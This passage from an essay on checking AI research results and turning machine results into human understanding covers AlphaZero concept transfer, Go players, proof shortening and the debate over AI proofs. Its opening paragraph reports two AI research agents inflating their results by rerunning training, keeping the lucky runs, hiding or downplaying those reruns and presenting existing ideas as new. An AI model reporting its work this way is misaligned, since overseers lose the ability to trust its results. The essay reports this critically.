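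Both agents wrote reports that made their results look better than they were. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will on average score about 1.5 points above its true level. Fable 5 had described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left its reruns out. The agents also presented existing ideas as new. Owen and Bye discovered all this by checking the work in detail, which uses up much of the time that an AI researcher is supposed to save.

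Other tests have had similar results. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked agents to write follow-ups to scientific papers and graded the results against criteria that scientists had verified. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), only 21 of 135 papers met all the criteria for research integrity, such as whether the reported numbers matched the recorded ones, and none of those 21 also met all the criteria for completeness and scientific quality. The other 114 papers were not necessarily fraudulent, because a language model did the grading and a paper failed a whole category if it failed a single criterion.

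AI systems can speed up research even if they do it badly alone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied their effect on research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. One likely reason AI systems can speed up research they do badly alone is that people at a company can give them the parts that are quick to test and make the harder judgements themselves.

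### How to place a new result

Someone faced with a new result from an AI system can start with three questions:

1. **Is there a precise statement?** Two informed people should be able to agree on what would make the result wrong. "This map has the same non-zero determinant everywhere" meets this standard. "This is the most promising research direction" doesn't, until somebody says what it promises and by when.
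2. **Is there an affordable check?** It could be a certificate, as for the Jacobian counterexample, a proof that a kernel accepts, or an experiment that other people can repeat. It is also worth asking which important properties the check would miss.
3. **Is there an early observable consequence?** It should appear while people can still change course, and they should be able to tell what caused it. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 workers do their jobs correctly. If it fails, a worker who made one part may never learn whether that part was to blame.

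Early consequences are most useful when people can recover from failure. In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky fears that people will have to solve the alignment problem on the first critical try, though he doesn't say that human science could never solve it given 100 years and unlimited retries.

The answers for several results are:

| Result | Precise statement? | Affordable check? | Early consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
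| Riemann proof in Lean | Yes | Yes, by program | Not needed |
| A method that is supposed to raise a model's test scores | Yes | Yes, by repeating the runs | Yes |
| A coding agent's claim to have read every file | Yes | Yes, from the log | Not needed |
| An agent's answer to an open-ended research question | Partly | Only by experts on that question | Sometimes, if others can build on it |
| An air conditioner's blueprint in the tenth century | Yes, that it cools a room | Not from the drawing | Yes, if somebody can build it |
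| A thirty-year pension plan | Only after somebody defines "better off" | Only for its arithmetic, sources and legality | Only for its first effects |

People may also be able to verify some parts of a result but not others. The pension plan might include a forecast of how many people will delay retirement in the first year. The government could check this forecast at the end of that year and stop the reform if the forecast was badly wrong. An accurate forecast would be some evidence that the system can predict how people respond to the reform, but much weaker evidence that it is right about their incomes in thirty years.

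## Turning machine results into human understanding

Even an accurate forecast from the pension plan wouldn't explain why people retire when they do. To explain that, somebody would have to turn what the system has learned into something people can use, and then check whether it worked.

### Testing whether people have learned anything

Schools test comprehension by having a child read a passage and then answer questions about it, including some whose answers the passage only implies. In 1988 Donald Michie, who also described the human window, proposed a similar test for machine learning. In his scheme, a weak learner gets better at its task as it sees more data. A strong learner also produces its rules in explicit symbols. A learner is ultra-strong only if people who study its rules then do better at the task than people who studied the same data by themselves.

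Thirty years later, *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) was the first to demonstrate a system that passed. The system used inductive logic programming, in which a program works out logical rules from examples. One of the paper's sample programs, put into English, has two rules: X is p of Y if X is p1 of somebody who is p1 of Y, and X is p1 of Y if X is Y's father or mother. A reader who sees that p1 means "parent" will realise that p means "grandparent", and can then answer questions about any family.

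The researchers define a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy of people's answers after they have studied it briefly. Accuracy depended on how complicated the program was and whether it contained symbols without meaningful names, such as p1. In the main experiment, people could not work out a relation from examples alone, but people who read the definition the machine had learned applied it correctly. So some ideas are hard for people to find but easy for them to learn, much as the factors of 8,051 are hard to find but easy to check.

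### When an explanation makes people worse

Explanations can also do harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measured the effect of an explanation as a simple difference:

effect = accuracy after examples and explanation − accuracy after examples alone

The researchers first tried teaching people noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect, partly because many of the adults already played well. They then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which a player wins by taking all three territories on an island or any three that share a resource. These winning sets match the lines on a noughts and crosses board, but few people notice.

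A program learned rules for winning, and the researchers turned them into text and pictures. The rule for winning in two moves depends on "pairs", meaning two of a player's pieces in a line whose third place is empty. You make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one, so you win by completing the other. The rule for winning in three moves adds a step at the start, in which you make one pair that your opponent has to block. Your next move then sets up the two-pair position.

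The main comparison had 29 people in each group, recruited online. Explanations improved performance on two-move wins (p = 0.028, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3 times in 100). They made no difference on one-move wins, and performance on three-move wins fell after people read them (p = 0.005). Only the drop on three-move wins remains statistically significant after correcting for having tested three kinds of position.

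Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window", which requires a rule to be small enough to learn and to take less effort to use than solving the problem directly. The one-move rule saves no effort, since looking for a winning move is just as easy without it. The three-move rule is too large to learn, and remembering only half of a rule may leave people worse off than just looking at the board. It has seven parts, and when people described their strategies in writing, they seldom got beyond two of them, or four in a small group of students.

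#### Explanations written by language models

People had written the explanation templates in those studies by hand, which is slow. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, had language models do it. The task was to find a faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible, and the strategy was to pick the test that comes closest to splitting the suspects in half. If p is the share of suspects on the smaller side of the split, a test is expected to yield this many bits of information:

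−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With eight suspects, a test that splits them into two groups of four yields 1 bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven yields 0.54 bits.

The researchers analysed results from 144 people. One group learned from practice problems with feedback, another also got the language models' explanations, and a third got short explanations written by experts. Everyone then tried new circuits and two other problems with the same structure: finding a clog in a network of water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of these problems, but with 40 to 62 people in each group, the trial could have missed a small benefit.

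Three language-model judges had rated the generated explanations highly. They even scored this style above handwritten templates that had helped people in earlier studies, because they found the templates lacking in depth and context. Yet among the 56 people who had started well, the short expert explanations produced a large improvement on circuits and the generated ones produced none. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result is tentative. The models that wrote the explanations are also old, and newer ones may write better. Still, the judges' high ratings did not match the benefit to people, which is a reason for caution about using a model's rating as a substitute for a trial with people.

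### AlphaZero and the four grandmasters

In the Island Game, the program's rules were already in symbols. But most superhuman systems are neural networks, which store what they have learned as numbers, so someone has to extract that knowledge before people can learn from it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games.

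#### Finding a concept

For any chess position, each layer of AlphaZero's network produces a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a weighting of that list, so that the weighted sum shows how strongly the concept is present. To find such weightings they used AlphaZero's search, which explores many possible continuations before choosing one. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and judged worse, and looked for a weighting v with

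v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the list of numbers for the preferred line and z⁻ the list for a worse one. (For something that AlphaZero tries to avoid, the inequality is reversed.) Suppose the lists were only three numbers long, (2, 5, 1) for the preferred line and (2, 3, 1) for the other. A weighting that looks only at the second number would tell them apart.

Many weightings satisfy conditions like these. The researchers chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which usually leaves most of the weights at zero. They did this because they thought a concept should be a single unit of knowledge with nothing irrelevant in it.

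#### Filtering for teachability and novelty

This method finds many candidate concepts, but most are useless. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another AI system that didn't have it. The researchers collected positions that illustrated the concept and checked whether training the system on some of them helped it with others. The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers compared the network's numbers for positions from AlphaZero's games with those for positions from human games, and kept concepts that contained information specific to AlphaZero's games.

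The earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that the first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, so nearly everything the method extracted from the network failed to help even another machine. The second filter removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates.

In one surviving example, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to the back row and begins moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This takes time and relieves the pressure on Black, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and say it is difficult to label without oversimplifying.

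#### Teaching it

The pupils were four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved a set of puzzles based on the concepts, then studied puzzles along with AlphaZero's moves, then solved a new set. Nobody gave them a verbal explanation. The score was the share of puzzles in which they found AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
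| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles across the three stages. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per stage for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean improvements of five, three, two and one puzzles, or a combined rise from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 52. This is probably more than luck, but nearly half of it comes from one player who started at zero. One of the concepts was not successfully taught. Each player was also compared only with their own earlier score, so they may have improved by getting used to a strange kind of puzzle rather than by learning a concept. Schut and colleagues say only that the results "suggest an improvement".

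The study comes close to Michie's test, since the players had to solve positions they hadn't seen. It's less clear that they fully understood the ideas, which would include being able to restate them, though their comments showed that they appreciated AlphaZero's plans. The experiment measured agreement with AlphaZero on selected puzzles, so it couldn't show whether the players won more games afterwards.

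Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for familiar concepts, such as control of the centre, in a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read these concepts from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy from the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play. The deeper layers may hold ideas that people could still learn, or they may hold something as useless to a human player as a tablebase.

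### What Go players learned

Go provides a much larger, unplanned experiment. Superhuman Go programs became freely available in 2017, and players have studied with them since. According to *Computers and chess masters*, the quality of professional players' moves had been fairly stable until 2017. It rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and within two years it had levelled off at about two percentage points higher than before. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

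Go players serving in the Korean Army had no access to the programs and didn't improve significantly, whereas players with access did. Army life may also have limited the soldiers' practice in other ways. Still, together with the timing of the improvement, this comparison is good evidence that the programs caused much of it.

Human Go play has moved sharply closer to the programs' choices since 2017, but players may have memorised the programs' moves rather than come to understand the game better. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* raises the possibility that people copied the machines' solutions and then passed them on. Copying would also make it harder to measure understanding, because researchers usually score a human move by using a strong program to rate it. A player who memorises the openings the program rates highly will score better on those moves even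 without understanding them.

There is some evidence that players don't just copy programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes a remarkable increase in new opening moves in human games between 2018 and 2021, along with better moves. *Computers and chess masters* adds that novelty and quality went together. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a move that is new to human play can still come from a program. A cleaner test would be to see whether players still did better in positions far from anything they had studied, as Schut and colleagues did on a tiny scale.

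### Shortening proofs by machine

A mathematician who wants to learn from a machine proof has an advantage over a Go player, because the proof contains every step. The trouble is usually that it contains too many. Here is the small theorem from earlier with an unnecessary step added:

```
theorem double_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k := by
  have h : n ≤ n + n := by omega
  refine ⟨n, ?_⟩
  omega
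```

The second line proves that n is no bigger than n + n, and no later line uses this. A program can find unused lines by deleting each line in turn and checking in Lean whether the proof still works. *NanoProof* (2026), a system that finds Lean proofs, does roughly this. It starts again after every successful deletion, because a step may become removable only after another is gone. In a representative training run, it simplified 59% of the proofs that had more than one step.

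*ProofOptimizer* (2025) trains a language model to rewrite long machine-written proofs, which can produce different, shorter arguments that deleting steps can't. The training needs no human examples of simplified proofs, since Lean can check each rewritten proof and a program can measure its length. The model more than halves the length of proofs on competition problems, according to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026).

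Older search methods can do well too. *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted* (2026) describes shortening proofs that one algebraic law implies another. Across 1,431 proofs, the average length fell only from 6.6 steps to 4.5, because most were short already. Among the 117 with at least 15 steps, the average reduction was 56.7%, and one proof went from 151 steps to 10.

Machine proofs are not always bloated. *Studying proof data with proof theory* notes that the first language-model prover for Lean produced proofs shorter than those in Mathlib more than a third of the time. The paper nevertheless conjectures that AI-generated proofs tend to be large in an "unnatural" way, and argues that a fair measurement must account for how much human-written proofs vary.

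Length is also only a rough guide to clarity, as the longer, readable edition of the Riemann proof shows. In the example above, `omega` does all the arithmetic without showing the steps, so a beginner would learn more from a longer proof that spelled them out. Researchers could test clarity directly by giving one group of readers the long version of a proof and another group the short one, then seeing which group could prove a related theorem.

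### Mathematicians rewriting a machine proof

The best example so far of people coming to understand an AI proof concerns Landau–Siegel zeros. These would be zeros of an L-function at a real number very close to 1, about as far as possible from where zeros would lie under the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Surprisingly, their existence would also have let mathematicians prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.

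OpenAI's October release included a proof that there are no such zeros. A month later, Quanta Magazine reported that mathematicians were competing to simplify it. Ben Green of Oxford worked out a particularly elegant version in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model, and said that "no human originality is claimed." Three others then used Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to refine Green's version. One of them, Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto, wrote the three-page version. Barreto says the proof got shorter because he was trying to use more elementary tools.

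Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who produced another version, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI system for the new ideas or the big picture, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks more questions when he gets stuck. He compares this to asking a human author to explain a paper. The AI's explanation could be wrong, or could describe a different argument from the paper's. But someone who fills in the details will usually discover this, and will end up with a proof he can reconstruct, which is what Kevin Buzzard means by understanding a proof.

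So the models that make proofs hard to read can also help people read them, at least when specialists already know the problem well.

#### Using a settled question to compare proofs

People can learn by comparing several proofs of the same theorem. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) proposed a way to do this that uses an old problem of Gauss's.

Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way. If you also allow √−5, this fails, because 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Gauss knew nine values of d for which unique factorisation holds in the number system built from √−d: 1, 2, 3, 7, 11, 19, 43, 67 and 163. He believed there were no others. In 1934 Heilbronn and Linfoot proved that there could be at most one more, but their argument gave no limit on how big it might be. Kurt Heegner ruled out a tenth value in 1952.

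A large tenth value would produce a Landau–Siegel zero roughly 1/√d away from 1. Any sufficiently explicit proof that such zeros don't exist therefore puts an upper limit on the tenth value. Before AI entered the field, the best limit from this kind of argument was e⁵⁵, or about 8 × 10²³, down from the original e⁷⁰⁰⁰.

Tao's challenge is to have AI tools work out the limit for every new proof, without using Heegner's method, which would be tedious to do by hand. A lower limit means a stronger argument, so comparing the limits would show what each way of arranging the proof gains or loses. The limits aren't needed to rule out a tenth value, which has already been done. But if one were low enough, a computer could check the remaining cases and give a new solution to Gauss's problem. Tao wants to use AI to improve human understanding instead of replacing it.

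### What is lost when results outrun understanding

Most results won't get this much attention. Mathematicians disagree about how much that matters, and the disagreement is partly about what mathematics is for.

#### Whether an unread proof is knowledge

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, criticising it, simplifying it and using it elsewhere, and that a proof by itself isn't enough. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to OpenAI's 722 papers, which they call industrial pollution. They argue that writing a proof now takes almost no effort, while human attention is as scarce as ever. In their view, a proof that nobody can read "fails to function as a proof at all", and checking it in Lean provides a single bit of information.

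They mainly argue that somebody has to check whether the formal definitions mean what mathematicians intend, that the proof checker and the software it runs on also need checking, and that even a perfect proof is useless if nobody can take ideas from it.

The first argument is sound as far as it goes, and it is the reason for the first of Buzzard's four questions. But DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems. The formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups contradict this. In the second argument, they say two checkers accepted the false Collatz proof because of shared blind spots, but the bugs were unrelated. Human reading can fail too. Specialists had known Walter's faulty argument for decades before the formalisation forced them to replace it.

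*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) answers the general thesis well. It agrees that acceptance is social but says the 1979 paper was wrong about "where the social process would end up." The Riemann certification fits this description because its participants were criticising a proof, with better tools than a referee has.

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) defends what it considers the surviving core of the 1979 argument, that mathematics is trustworthy because people read it, so unreadable mathematics can't be trusted. This seems too strong. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that is certain to give the right answer if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds. Now that the hypothesis has been proved, a programmer who uses the test has a guarantee that nobody had in October, even without reading any of the proof. DeMillo and Lipton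 anticipate this objection and reply that a theorem of the form "if the hypothesis is true, then …" was valid all along. That's correct, but the programmer needed to know that the test always gives the right answer, not just that it does if the hypothesis is true.

Their third argument holds up better, because a graduate student can't build on a guarantee like this. They suggest that anyone with an important AI proof should present one theorem at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer questions from the audience. Jack Thorne's lecture at Cambridge was a step in that direction, though he had to work out the proof first.

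#### Theorems as a by-product

*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) starts from the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems alone. David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, uses his own work as evidence. He ranks a theorem in an old, unsubmitted preprint as his second-best result, yet says it is shockingly easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and inventing definitions that made it easy to state. Those definitions later appeared in a 700-page book and helped him solve a well-known problem that made his reputation.

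Bessis complains that the mathematics profession rewards people for proving the hardest theorems and gives little credit for definitions or explanations. If he's right, AI systems threaten the work that earns jobs and prizes more than they threaten the work that matters most.

The weakness in this view is that people can feel they understand something that is false. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) mostly agree with Bessis in *After Math*. They say that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof gave mathematicians an answer but not yet a solution, because a solution needs an argument that people can understand and use. But they think it is at least as serious a failure when a brilliant idea lacks a complete proof. Such an idea can block progress in a field, because others can't safely build on it and get little credit for completing the proof. Their example is one of Thurston's own theorems about three-dimensional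 spaces, which two critics said had become a "roadblock rather than an inspiration".

Another example comes from Bessis, who says his best theorem is one he never wrote down. He announced it in a remark on the last slide of a talk, hoping that somebody younger would work it out properly, and now thinks that claiming it removed anyone's reason to do so. A proof would have let other people use the idea, and a machine could perhaps write one for him now.

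#### A library with every proof in it

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto is more cheerful. He imagines a library, built by superintelligent AI systems, that contains every possible proof. Mathematicians could read anything in it but could never write a new proof. "They would be unbelievably excited, and immediately get to work," he wrote in an essay that Scientific American quotes. He says his own job wouldn't change, because it is already to try to understand things.

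The race to simplify the Landau–Siegel proof looks a lot like Litt's prediction coming true. But readers' limited time would be a bigger problem in his library than it is in mathematics today. If a specialist needed a week to read each of OpenAI's papers properly, the October release alone would take about 14 years. In a library of all proofs, nearly every book would be correct but interest no one, so readers would depend on the people or machines that recommended books. Litt could fairly answer that choosing what to read would then be part of the work.

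Someone also has to pay the people who work to understand machine results. In a report described by Quanta Magazine, 32 mathematicians who met at Harvard say research is changing so fast that departments might let job candidates leave future plans out of their research statements. This suggests universities can adapt, but they have hired and promoted people mainly for proving new theorems, and it isn't obvious that they would support as many people to understand theorems that have already been proved.

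#### Whether a solution can spoil a problem

Terence Tao has warned that undigested machine solutions can contaminate a problem by discouraging people from looking for more instructive routes. In the case of the Navier–Stokes problem, engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience what the equations can do, so a yes-or-no answer was never going to change their work much. Mathematicians valued the problem because attempts to solve it produced new methods. Once a machine has given an answer from which they learn little, they have less reason to attempt it themselves.

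Tao is describing a loss of incentive, and incentives can change. DeMillo and Lipton, who share his dislike of undigested proofs, point out that mathematicians have often honoured a second proof. Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg were greatly admired for an elementary proof of the prime number theorem, half a century after others first proved the theorem. Gauss's problem about unique factorisation is an even better example. Heegner settled it in 1952, and Dorian Goldfeld found a quite different way to limit the tenth value in 1976. In 2026, Tao is using the problem to get new ideas out of AI proofs.

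Some of the loss is still real. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal had spent decades trying to prove that Landau–Siegel zeros don't exist, and found it emotional to see the proof. Number theorists had also worked out in detail what would follow if the zeros did exist. "It's all moot now," he told Quanta. The activity since October shows that people will keep working on a famous problem for at least a few weeks after a machine solves it, but we can't tell from that what they would have discovered if the problem had stayed open for another twenty years.
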